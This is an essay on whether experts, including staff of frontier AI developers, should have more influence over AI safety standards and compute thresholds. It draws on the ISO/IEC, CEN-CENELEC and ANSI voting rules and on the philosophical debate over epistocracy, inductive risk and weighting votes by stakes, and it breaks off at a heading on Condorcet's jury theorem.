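# Should experts have more say in writing AI safety standards? Competence, equal voice and the interests of developers

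## How AI safety standards and compute rules are written, and how participants gain weight

AI safety standards specify how companies should build, test or manage AI systems to prevent them from causing serious harm. Legislatures rarely write these details themselves and leave most of them to committees, agencies and sometimes the developers. Participants are there mostly because they know something about the technology.

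In a typical decision, a committee sets the amount of training computation above which an outside body must test an AI model for safety. If the threshold is too low, small companies and university groups pay to test models that pose little danger, and if it is too high, a dangerous model may go on sale before anyone outside the company has examined it. The committee includes an engineer from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), a civil servant, an academic and someone from a consumer organisation. The engineer probably knows better than the others how developers count computation and what a model of a given size can do. She may also know that her employer's next model will be just above one of the proposed thresholds.

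### Kinds of rule and their legal force

The committee's line could end up in several kinds of document. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a law review article that favours governing AI mainly through private standards, describes a standard as a commonly agreed way of doing something. Technical standards cover matters such as test procedures and data formats. Management standards cover how an organisation assigns responsibilities and handles risk. Companies adopt both kinds voluntarily, but a standard can gain legal force if a statute requires compliance, a customer writes it into a contract, or a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

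The European Union has a more formal route. When the European Commission wants technical detail to support a law, it can ask the European standards organisations to write a harmonised standard. Under the European Union's Regulation 1025/2012 (2012), a product that follows such a standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the matching legal requirements. A company may prove compliance in some other way, but it then has to construct the proof itself, and many companies will find it cheaper to follow the standard. For the EU's AI Act, the standards are written by Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which was set up by CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations. JTC 21 is preparing harmonised standards for what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring.

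Providers of general-purpose models instead have the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Act also lets the Commission give a code general validity across the EU, which would bring it much closer to law.

A company safety framework is a document that an AI developer writes and can revise. It typically names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests for them, and the safeguards the company will apply if a model reaches a set threshold. A legislature can give frameworks legal force by requiring companies to have one and follow it, as California did for the largest frontier developers in 2025. The state then enforces commitments that the company largely chose.

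### Training compute as a dividing line

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. It is a count of work done, whereas FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

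C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For each parameter and token, the hardware performs about two operations to compute the model's prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ but below one of 10²⁵.

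A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The AI Act and California's law both contain one. Its main attraction is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, while a test of dangerous capabilities needs a model to test. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wanted safety rules to apply to models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, before anyone knew whether they did. They suggested a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify those models, but said regulators should refine the scope over time because better data and algorithms can also produce leading models. They left the exact scope to further analysis and a wider range of actors. Seven of the 24 listed authors gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. These affiliations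 show how early developers' staff joined the discussion of where rules should apply, but they don't alone show whether the proposal was good or bad for those companies.

Besides setting the number, a committee has to decide whether the total includes abandoned training runs, later fine-tuning, and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Someone who has trained a large model will see at once how much these choices matter, but someone without that experience may not know there is a choice to make.

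### What the voting rules weigh

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are national standards bodies, and companies have no vote. ISO describes the principle as "one country, one vote", so a country with several frontier developers has the same voting weight as a country with none. A single set of procedures for both organizations took effect on 5 October 2026, on the timetable that ISO (2026) had sent to its committees in May.

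Under the Directives of ISO/IEC (2026), a draft standard passes its main ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries that have agreed to work actively on the committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions don't count, nor do negative votes without comments "of a technical nature".

That last condition can change a result. Suppose that 30 participating members vote on the compute line and no other country does, with 21 in favour and 9 against. The 70% support meets the first condition, but the draft fails because 30% of the votes are negative. If two of the nine objectors gave no technical reasons, their votes are not counted and the draft passes by 21 to 7, with exactly a quarter opposed. A country that objects because nobody asked the public what level of risk it would accept has to put that objection in technical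 terms or persuade the committee's officers that it is already technical. If the country and the officers disagree, the dispute goes to the technical management board. In the earlier ballot on whether to start a project, any written justification is enough, and the secretariat may not judge its validity.

European voting gives populous countries more weight. Under the CEN-CENELEC (2026) regulations, a CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A few large countries with more than 35% of that population between them can therefore block a text that every other member supports. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the votes when weighted by country. A joint committee such as JTC 21 follows the rules of whichever organisation leads the piece of work.

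Under CEN's *Voting policy*, standards that the Commission has requested, including those for the AI Act, go through a further check called "double counting". One count covers all members, and another covers only the "Blue-type" members, essentially the national bodies of the EU and the wider European Economic Area. If the Blue-type members approve a standard, it passes even when the full membership has rejected it. If only the full membership approves, the members discuss the standard, and if they can't agree, the Blue-type members decide. The EU changed its law in 2022 to bring this about. The change shifts power between countries, regardless of how much any voter knows about AI.

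The United States comes closest to a rule about interests. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American national standards and expects their voting bodies to be balanced across interest categories. An ANSI notice for a standard on emergency call handling listed users, producers and general interest. ANSI's long-standing criteria say that no single category should hold a majority of the voting body, or more than one-third for safety standards. On a body of twelve, producers could hold up to six seats for an ordinary standard and up to four for a safety standard. How well this restrains developers depends on how members are classified. A consultant whose main client is a developer, or a customer whose business runs on the developer's models, might sit in a different category and want much the same outcome.

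These systems weight countries, populations or interests, and none of them gives an extra vote for competence. The ISO/IEC rules do take competence into account in two cases. A participating country that consistently lacks the expertise to vote may become an observer. A committee may also ask permission to proceed with experts from fewer countries than the usual minimum of four or five, if only a very small number of countries have the relevant knowledge. Frontier AI looks like a field where this second exception could matter.

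### Weight without a vote

By the time countries vote, most of the text is settled. Much of the influence over it lies with the working group that drafts it, and in both systems that group consists mainly of individual experts nominated by national bodies. In ISO/IEC, only registered members may attend, apart from guests, whom the convenor may invite to at most two meetings. Nomination is the main point at which competence counts. It also gives employers a way in, and company staff fill many of the seats in the European AI committee. The experts serve "in a personal capacity", which means that they don't speak for the national body that appointed them, but they may still be paid by a company with a stake in the result.

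A large company has another advantage at the national level, where, according to CEN-CENELEC's guidance for partner organisations, "national opinions are formed, votes are decided". Where national rules permit, a firm with offices in ten countries can put people forward in all ten, which a consumer group in one country cannot do. European consumer and trade union organisations can get observer status and appoint experts to working groups, but observers have no vote.

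Writing the first draft probably gives a participant more influence than any single committee seat. Under the ISO/IEC rules, whoever proposes a new standard nominates the project leader and should make every effort to supply a first draft. In the compute example, if that draft sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and uses a definition that leaves out fine-tuning, anyone who wants a change has to justify it and supply precise replacement wording. The drafter has chosen which questions look open, even though later drafts may differ greatly from the first.

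The chair has no vote in either system but has considerable power. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, which interests count as concerned and whether the opposition is important enough to hold up the draft. If the consumer organisation objects to the compute line at every meeting, the chair can record the objection and carry on. The objector can appeal, and countries can still vote the draft down later. In a CEN working group, the convenor also assesses consensus, with the group's agreement, before a draft moves up, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*.

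Seeing a draft early matters because the text becomes harder to change as it advances. CEN-CENELEC's regulations discourage sharing working documents outside the participating bodies, and the public can comment only after the committee has reached consensus on a draft. At the final ISO/IEC ballot, a country can vote yes or no, but the committee no longer accepts technical changes. A presentation on JTC 21 in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) recommended that public authorities sit in on national committees to "get early insights". If governments need a seat on a committee to learn what is coming, a small charity without one is at a disadvantage.

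Participants can also influence laws and codes of practice through private meetings. An official choosing a compute threshold may ask developers what they expect to train next year, and may have no other good source. Other participants can't answer claims made in these meetings if they never hear them. The meetings may also leave no record, whereas a standards committee's formal ballots and appeals do.

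Taking part in this work takes years, and someone has to pay for it. An ISO/IEC project may run for 36 months, with a possible extension of twelve. A country that misses two successive committee meetings and has no expert on the work loses its participating status unless it becomes active again, and inactive experts can lose their places. The Commission asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023, and in September 2025 JTC 21 did not expect its first mature drafts until the final quarter of that year. A company can make the work part of an employee's job, which a volunteer or a two-person charity usually can't do. JTC 21 has a task group that works to bring in missing stakeholders and publishes its newsletter with help from the European Trade Union Confederation. Participants also need technical knowledge, since someone who cannot follow a definition of training compute is unlikely to change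 it. The same Council presentation listed the large number of experts new to standards drafting among the committee's difficulties.

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 standards experts, using standards on fairness and bias in language models as a case study. The interviewees valued the international standards bodies' reputation and robust processes, but pointed to difficulties with participation, value-laden issues and the speed of the technology. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should keep to well-established issues and leave the newest technical ones to specialised intermediaries working with regulators. That might produce better technical rules, but it would also tend to let a smaller group, chosen more for their expertise, set the compute threshold.

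Competence weighting means giving participants more influence because they know more about the subject. It can thus happen through seats, drafting roles or access while every country keeps its equal vote. This raises two questions. The first is whether knowing more about frontier models justifies having more say over the rules for them. The second is how much weight to give experts' advice when they have a stake in the outcome, as when an engineer on the committee is right about how to count FLOP but her employer would save a great deal of money if the threshold were set where she recommends. Mueller and Yoo observe that the people with the deepest technical expertise often have interests that diverge from the public's, while those best placed to speak for the public tend to lack the technical fluency to write workable rules. They think that good institutional design can manage this.

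## Philosophical arguments for and against giving experts more say

Philosophers have mostly argued about expertise and power with elections in mind. Plato wanted the wise to rule, and political philosophers now use the word epistocracy for any system that distributes political power by knowledge or competence, though few of them support it. Many of the arguments for and against epistocracy also apply to a committee setting a compute threshold, but some are stronger in that case and others weaker.

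### Extra votes and disqualified voters

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for extra votes in 1861. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, wanted almost every adult to have a vote, but he saw two dangers in an electorate made up mostly of manual workers: a low standard of political intelligence, and laws that served one class. His argument for giving educated people additional votes runs roughly like this:

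1. When two people share a concern and disagree about it, one of them has to give way.
2. It is a greater injustice for the better judgement to give way to the worse than for the worse to give way to the better.
3. Nobody can reliably tell which of two individuals is wiser, but education and occupation are a fair guide across large groups.
4. Educated people should therefore have more votes, while everyone else keeps at least one.

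Mill rejected wealth as a qualification for extra votes, except as a stopgap, because becoming rich depends more on luck than merit. He proposed using occupation until the country had a trustworthy system of examinations. Employers and bankers would get extra votes after perhaps three years in their work, while members of professions that required an examination or serious study for entry could have them at once. He also wanted voluntary examinations through which even the poorest person could qualify for extra votes.

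A compute threshold is a joint concern, since the committee has to settle on one number for everybody. Competence is also easier to identify than it was for Mill, because an examiner can test whether someone can count the FLOP in a training run but can't test for political wisdom in the same way. Occupation, however, is a worse test here. Mill could infer something from a banker's job about the man's intelligence, and also about which laws would suit him. Competence and interest are even harder to separate in frontier AI, because people learn most about frontier models by working for a company that trains them.

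Mill held that extra votes must never allow the people who hold them, or the class to which they mainly belong, to outweigh the rest of the community. He wanted them "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". On a committee of four, an engineer with three votes could block the other three members, and with four votes she would decide alone. A group can exceed Mill's limit on a standards body even if nobody has extra votes. Furendal reports in *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* that over half the members of the European joint committee working on the AI Act represent corporate interests. Countries cast the final votes, but during drafting, an equal voice for each expert gives those companies more influence than Mill would allow on any question where they want the same thing.

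The contemporary philosopher Jason Brennan starts from the rights of the people who have to live with a decision. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan describes three juries. One ignores the evidence, another reasons from conspiracy theories, and a third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. No government should enforce their verdicts, he argues, even if a verdict happens to be correct. He draws from this what he calls the competence principle, and applies it to voting:

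1. It is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision that incompetent or morally unreasonable people made, or that anyone made incompetently.
2. Elections have consequences of this kind, and nobody can opt out of the result.
3. Many voters are badly informed about politics or reason badly about it.
4. Universal suffrage is therefore unjust, and a system that admitted only competent voters would be less so.

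Brennan's example of such a system is a voter examination, which he concedes for the sake of argument would also be unjust. He later considered more options in his book *Against Democracy*. *Return of the Philosopher King?* (Brennan, 2016), an extract from a draft of that book, lists extra votes of the kind Mill proposed, a veto for an expert body, votes weighted by quiz results, and a lottery whose winners may vote after completing some training.

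How far the principle applies to standard-setting depends on how binding the standard is. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard, but a threshold in a statute coerces them, and a harmonised standard is nearly as coercive when any other way of proving compliance costs too much. The people a dangerous model might injure can't opt out either. So there is a good case that whoever sets a compute threshold should understand it. Someone who doesn't know that fine-tuning uses compute, for example, shouldn't decide whether the threshold counts it.

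This argument supports requiring a minimum level of competence, but not giving the greatest expert on the committee the greatest say. Under an ISO/IEC rule of this kind, a country that consistently lacks expertise may become an observer, while the remaining countries keep equal votes.

The jury analogy also counts against letting the engineer decide. Brennan points out that American courts dismiss jurors for bias as well as for incompetence. In a case against a manufacturer, the court would not put one of the company's engineers on the jury, however well she understood the product. She would instead testify as a witness, and the other side would cross-examine her. If standards committees followed the analogy fully, experts with a stake in the outcome would give evidence and other people would decide.

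Brennan himself worries that interest groups might fight for control of the agency running a voter examination, and he suggests trying it first in one small, relatively uncorrupt American state. An examination in frontier AI would have the same weakness, because the obvious people to write it are those who train the models.

### A committee already chosen for skill

A narrower argument avoids most objections to epistocracy because it doesn't affect the right to vote, and nobody has a right to sit on a standards committee. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature delegates a task, and national bodies pick people who can do it. If the legislature may delegate the task and choose delegates for their skill, it may presumably also give the more skilled delegates more say. Nobody loses standing as a citizen, because the legislature can take the task back. Brennan notes that governments already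 require judges to be qualified and would not let just anyone run the central bank.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and defend representative democracy as a kind of epistocracy. Elected representatives have far more power than other citizens. Elections can select capable people, and holding office gives them reasons to take decisions seriously that someone with one vote among millions lacks. Both mechanisms are weaker for a standards committee, because voters don't choose an engineer on the committee and her managers decide whether she keeps her job.

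The delegation also covers only the task the legislature handed over. If that task is to define training compute so that two companies would count the same run the same way, it seems sensible to give extra weight to people who have counted it. If the task is to make sure that models are safe, the committee has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and practice in counting FLOP doesn't qualify anyone to do that. Furendal accepts that delegation to experts is not wrong in itself and mentions central banking as a precedent. But a central banker normally leaves her commercial bank before she starts setting interest rates, while the engineer is still employed by the developer. The argument from delegation is still better than Mill's or Brennan's for standard-setting, provided that the task is narrow and the legislature can overrule the result.

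### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund, the best-known opponent of epistocracy, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more than others about which is which. *Authority and Expertise* points out that if there were no political expertise, it would be difficult to make sense of how people criticise politicians or choose between candidates. Estlund objects to the inference that people who know better should therefore have power. Replying to the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks any expert who claims extra votes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

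To close the gap, the expert needs a further principle, perhaps that whoever knows best may make and enforce the law. Estlund applies this to religion. If the principle held, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether they were correct. He thinks hardly anyone would accept this, and that the principle is no more acceptable when applied to economists.

What he proposes instead is a requirement of general acceptability. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), applies it to Mill, and the argument has this shape:

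1. Political authority needs a justification that no qualified point of view rejects. A view can be mistaken and still be qualified, but crazy or vicious views are not.
2. For any group that claims to rule more wisely than others, someone with a qualified view can doubt the claim.
3. So the group's superior wisdom, even if real, cannot justify giving it more power.

Estlund devotes most of his argument to defending the claim that doubt will always be possible, using what he calls the demographic objection. Even if everyone agrees that education improves judgement, and that a population would rule itself better if more of its members were educated, it doesn't follow that the educated part of a half-educated population rules better than the whole. That part may have other features that do more harm than the education does good. For example, if the people who sought education happened to be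 more racist than the rest, their racism might cancel the benefit.

An epistocrat could try to correct the group's makeup by choosing educated people whose race, class and gender match the population's. Estlund replies that some biases are hard to test for and others may not have occurred to anyone. It is not unreasonable to suspect such a bias, given the history of arrangements that privileged some citizens. Under the acceptability requirement, reasonable suspicion is enough to block the extra votes.

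In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens illustrate a general point about selection by comparing competence with statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe the drugs to people at high risk. Similarly, whatever leads people to acquire political knowledge may also give them attitudes that make them vote worse.

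Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a committee member without technical knowledge has a 50% chance of picking the better of two thresholds, that knowledge adds 20 percentage points, and that working for a developer subtracts 25. A knowledgeable outsider is then right 70% of the time and a knowledgeable employee of a developer 45%. If four in five knowledgeable people work for developers, the average for knowledgeable people is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 70% = 50%, the same as for people without knowledge. Selecting members for knowledge alone would therefore gain the committee nothing, even though knowledge improves each person's judgment. Selecting for both knowledge and independence would gain it 20 percentage points.

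Nobody knows the real figures, and Ingham and Wiens conclude only that there is no good reason to expect the competent group to do better, not that universal suffrage is superior. Their doubt also depends on there being no agreed way to check who voted correctly. Some of a standards committee's questions have answers that can be checked. Another engineer can recalculate the FLOP in a training run and expose the bias if the first engineer's figure was too low, but nobody can check in the same way whether 10²⁵ is the right threshold.

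Estlund has to hypothesize a hidden bias in an educated electorate, but one likely source of bias on an AI committee is obvious. He treats self-interest as a special case of the demographic objection. If the people given more say were a random sample of the population's interests, their selfishness would roughly cancel out. Selfishness does harm when they share unusual interests, as the employees of a handful of developers do.

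Estlund's acceptability requirement is easier to meet in standard-setting than in politics on some questions, and about as hard to meet on others. He says that people more readily admit that there are experts on technical matters than on moral ones, but that purely technical expertise would justify less authority. Hardly anyone could reasonably deny that an engineer is better than a civil servant at estimating training compute. But reasonable people disagree about who is an expert on whether a model is *safe enough*, and candidates might include accident investigators and specialists in biological weapons as well as people who build models.

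Estlund also argues that the value of discussion does not justify equal votes, since the wise could listen to everyone else and then vote among themselves. The same reasoning works against the experts. A committee can hear everything the engineer knows and leave the vote to others, so her useful knowledge does not by itself justify giving her more votes. She would need to show that people without her background tend to misunderstand or ignore her advice.

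### What Brennan says in reply

Brennan agrees that being an expert doesn't make anyone the boss. His "anti-authority tenet" is that ignorant or morally unreasonable people should not be bosses either, and that this justifies removing or reducing their power.

Brennan also argues that democracies fail Estlund's acceptability requirement all the time. Any voting age excludes some younger people who would vote well, and a reasonable person could object to whatever age the law sets. He thinks this injustice is real but small, and that the injustice of a fair voter exam would be similarly small because almost anyone could study and pass. A test of competence in frontier AI would be less open. Developers keep much of what they know about training large models secret, so a consumer representative could study for years without learning it.

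Brennan (2020), in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, replies that the demographic objection counts against ordinary democracy too, because richer, employed and middle-aged people vote at higher rates, so voters never match the population. He ranks eight systems by how much extra power they give to advantaged voters. In the best, everyone votes and the government estimates statistically what the same public would want if fully informed, correcting for demographic influence. The lottery with training comes next, and ordinary democracies are in the middle. Mill's extra votes are second from last and restricting the vote to people who prove competent is last, so Brennan himself ranks the two most familiar forms of epistocracy below democracy on this measure.

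The part of his reply most relevant to standards is the comparison with actual practice. Equal votes in a standards body don't produce equal influence, because taking part requires years of paid time. If a committee gave no weight to competence, the extra influence would probably go to whoever could afford to attend, and many of those people would be developers anyway. A committee could also roughly follow the statistical scheme by asking many AI specialists where they would put the threshold, recording who employs them, and estimating what equally informed people with no stake would choose. The estimate would be meaningful only if there were enough informed people outside the companies.

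Brennan's final defence is that a sufficiently better outcome might justify an unjust procedure. Estlund considers a version of this question, asking how robust the requirement of democracy is when unequal voting would perform profoundly better. People who expect AI to cause catastrophes may find the question pressing. But the argument would favour developers' staff only with evidence that they choose safer thresholds than other informed people do, and philosophical argument can't supply that evidence.

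### What people outside the room know

Epistemic democrats believe that democratic procedures are justified at least partly because they tend to reach good decisions. They therefore dispute the assumption that relevant knowledge is concentrated among experts. Anderson (2006) argues in *The Epistemology of Democracy* that democracy is a way of pooling information scattered widely across society, and of learning from mistakes through elections, protest and discussion. She illustrates this with community forestry groups in South Asia, which suppressed the participation of women, who gathered much of the firewood and fodder, and so lost what the women knew about the forest.

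Anderson's argument, applied to compute thresholds, has two parts. First, the people who know what effects a rule has often don't know how models work. A university laboratory knows what an outside test would cost it, and a hospital knows what happens when a model that its software relies on changes without warning. Second, nobody will set the threshold correctly the first time, so the committee needs people who will complain when it is wrong.

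However, companies that have to pay for unnecessary tests because a threshold is too low notice within months and protest. The people put at risk by a threshold that is too high usually don't know it, and the first feedback may be an accident. A committee that only responded to dissent would therefore tend to raise the threshold. Anderson's model works best where errors show up early and are tolerable, so somebody would have to collect the missing evidence deliberately for this kind of rule, for instance by testing a sample of models below the threshold.

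*Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* adds a reason not to treat persistent dissent as mere error. Those who still disagree look mistaken if there is a correct answer and the majority has probably found it, but their disagreement may bring out poorly understood aspects of a problem. This matters for the chair's power to decide that an objection doesn't amount to sustained opposition. A consumer organisation that objects to the same line at every meeting may have nothing new to say, or it may have found something that the engineers' framing leaves out.

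Hélène Landemore makes a more general argument for inclusion in *Democratic Reason* (2012). She argues that groups solve problems well when their members think differently. Since no one can predict which questions politics will raise or whose way of thinking will help, including everyone is the safest way to get that variety. Her example of deliberation is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade and so helps undermine the prosecution's case. She also relies on formal theorems about juries and diverse groups, which are open to dispute.

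Landemore's reasoning is weakest where the question is narrow and its type is known in advance. If a committee has to say how many operations a training run involves, ten extra people who have never trained a model will add little. Her reasoning is much stronger when the committee is choosing what to regulate, since somebody from outside the industry may be the first to ask whether compute is the right thing to measure. But Estlund's observation about listening and voting applies to her argument too. A committee could gather these varied views in consultations and leave the decision to a few people. An equal vote mainly stops those few from ignoring what they heard.

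### Citizens choose aims, experts choose means

If both sides have a point, it is natural to divide the work between citizens and experts. Thomas Christiano has developed the best-known version of this idea, in works including *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012). Citizens, as equals, should choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while experts and officials should work out how to achieve those aims. He argues that people can judge what matters to them and to others, but that judging the means would take "an immense amount of social science", in a passage Brennan quotes, along with many particular facts. Citizens could acquire this knowledge only by giving up their other work.

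Citizens then have to make sure that the experts pursue the aims they were given. Christiano relies on competition between experts and on people with partial understanding, such as policy staff, who can follow enough of the argument to notice when it goes wrong. Frontier AI would have less competition and fewer such people than a field like economics, because so few people outside the companies have seen a large training run.

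On this view, the legislature might decide that an outside body must test any model that could seriously help someone cause mass casualties, and that society will bear a certain cost for this. The committee would then express that aim as a threshold in FLOP, giving the engineer's opinion plenty of weight because the remaining questions are technical. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of how much power the public's choice would have. At the lowest democratic level, a public process only informs whoever decides. At the next, its decision takes effect unless the authority uses a predetermined procedure to amend or veto it, and at the level above that, its decision is binding. Christiano's division of labour would be mostly nominal if the public's view on acceptable risk only informed the committee, because the committee would still decide how much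 risk to accept.

Standards procedures make it hard to separate aims from means, because a country that disagrees with the aim of an ISO/IEC draft has to word its objection as a technical one about means.

### How much evidence of danger is enough

A deeper difficulty is that it may not be possible to separate aims from means. Philosophers of science discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the standard argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

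The committee faces this choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outside test costs €2 million and always catches a dangerous model. The engineer and the consumer representative agree on how likely models of each size are to be dangerous, but they disagree about how much weight to give the harm if one goes undetected. The engineer puts it at €200 million and the consumer representative at €2 billion. Testing is worthwhile when the probability of danger multiplied by the harm exceeds the cost of the test.

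| Training compute (FLOP) | Agreed chance that a model is dangerous | Expected harm, engineer's valuation | Expected harm, consumer representative's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.05% | €0.1 million | €1 million |
| 10²⁵ | 0.3% | €0.6 million | €6 million |
| 10²⁶ | 2% | €4 million | €40 million |

An engineer and a consumer representative can accept the same technical facts and still disagree about which AI models should be tested. The engineer might set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and the consumer representative at 10²⁵. Further study of the models would not settle this, because they disagree about how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with testing a harmless one.

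The engineer's employer would calculate differently, because it pays the full €2 million for a test but would bear only part of the harm from an accident. If that part were 1% of €2 billion, the company would face an expected loss of €0.4 million at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a test would not be worth the cost to the company even there. An engineer who had absorbed her company's view of what is reasonable would recommend a higher threshold, and might sincerely describe it as a technical judgement.

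Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others act on them. This would preserve Christiano's division of labour, since the engineer would estimate the probabilities, and elected politicians or a panel of citizens would decide how much weight to give the harm. Within limits, this is good advice for a committee, because a draft that showed the probabilities and the valuation separately would let outsiders see which of the two they disagreed with.

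Rudner had already anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who reports a probability has decided that the evidence is good enough to support that figure. Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showing that scientists make such decisions throughout a study. In one of her cases, different groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. Pathologists who classify more borderline slides as tumours will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms.

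Tests of AI models contain borderline cases too. A model may give a novice correct instructions for seven of ten steps towards a dangerous weapon, and an evaluator has to decide whether this counts as a dangerous capability. If the evaluator says no, the committee receives a lower estimate of the chance of danger for models of that size, and that estimate already reflects the evaluator's value judgement.

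So the probabilities in the table also depend on value judgements, though less than the threshold does. Douglas argues that values may influence how much evidence someone demands but may not replace evidence. The committee could ask the engineer to report how her estimate changes if she counts the borderline cases the other way. If the line doesn't move, the value judgement made no practical difference, and her expertise deserves the weight that Christiano would give it. But if it moves a long way, people accountable to the public should make the choice.

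### Weight according to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose a different basis for unequal influence, arguing that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. People already accept this in small matters, as when the residents of a street have more say than the rest of the town over parking there. The principle also has the advantage that if everyone votes for their own interest and votes are weighted by stakes, the option with the larger total benefit wins.

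Weighting votes on the compute threshold by each participant's stake would give developers a substantial voice and the public a bigger one. In a hypothetical case, a lower threshold would cost 20 companies €5 million each and spare each of 450 million Europeans an expected loss of €1. The developers' stakes would total €100 million and the public's €450 million, so the companies would have about 18% of the weight. Counted as a single participant, each company would have five million times as much weight as any one citizen, but all the companies together could not outvote the public.

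Competence weighting would give developers' staff more influence because of what they know, and leave most of the public with almost none. Stakes weighting would instead treat the companies openly as interested parties, which is a more honest description of part of their role. Nobody would then have to pretend that the engineer speaks as a neutral expert when she objects to the cost.

Weighting influence by stakes has serious problems of its own. Someone has to measure the stakes, and the public's stake depends on how dangerous the models are. If the engineer convinces the committee that the expected loss is ten cents per person, the public's total falls to €45 million and the developers' share of the weight rises to 69%. Her expertise would then determine how much power her employer has. Companies can also document their costs in detail, while members of the public mostly don't know what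 they stand to lose and may be hard to bring together. And a euro of lost profit is not obviously the same kind of stake as a euro's worth of risk to someone's life.

ANSI's criterion that producers should hold no more than a third of the seats for a safety standard conflicts with strict proportionality between power and stakes, since producers may well have the most at stake per person. The limit makes sense as protection against a well-organised minority, a danger that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's arithmetic doesn't account for.

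### Knowledge without authorisation

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political scientists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply democratic theory to AI companies and separate several kinds of authority that organisations outside government can have. A company has epistemic authority when others trust it to judge what counts as knowledge about AI, and market authority when its economic position lets it influence decisions. Campaign groups may have moral authority because they pursue aims that people generally consider good. The big developers have both epistemic and market authority, so a government that wants their knowledge also has to deal with their market power.

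None of this authorises them to decide for other people. In Erman and Furendal's account, a body gains authority directly through a democratic procedure, as when citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirectly when an authorised body delegates a task to it. Companies that take part in rule-making "do not represent anyone but themselves", and passing on citizens' concerns would not make them representatives. They can at most be "agents of democracy", which support values such as transparency and accountability, and only if their commitments are more than an attempt to win customers' trust. Erman and Furendal think that delegation to non-state bodies can work. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. But states have typically delegated such tasks to civil society organisations, not companies.

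The AI Act arguably does delegate authority. Elected legislators passed the law, the Commission asked the European standards organisations for standards, and national bodies nominated the experts. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) uses the phrase "chain of legitimacy" for the idea that authority has to come from somewhere, and these steps resemble such a chain. But they give authority to the committee, not to its members' employers. The engineer has authority to help draft a definition of training compute because a national body nominated her. Her company's knowledge may be why she was nominated, but it doesn't give the company a mandate to choose how much risk Europeans should accept.

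Erman and Furendal's approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024) is less helpful on how much weight the engineer should have once the committee is doing what it was asked to do. They assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, which many different arrangements could meet. Furendal's work on standards bodies is more specific. He assesses them by whether their experts are free from undue influence, whether they reason soundly and draw on a wide enough range of expertise, and whether technical authority is balanced with democratic accountability. The engineer could reason very well and still lack independence, and a committee that gave her more weight for her reasoning would also give more weight to any undue influence on her.

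## Formal models of weighted votes and interested advice

How much weight to give an expert with a stake depends partly on how often she is right, how often her employer's interest decides her vote, and how good the other members are. Mathematicians and economists have built models that vary these quantities one at a time. The models can show how much partiality (a tilt towards one's own interest, knowing or not) it takes to cancel a given amount of competence, but they contain no information about how competent or partial real engineers are.

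### Condorcet's jury theorem

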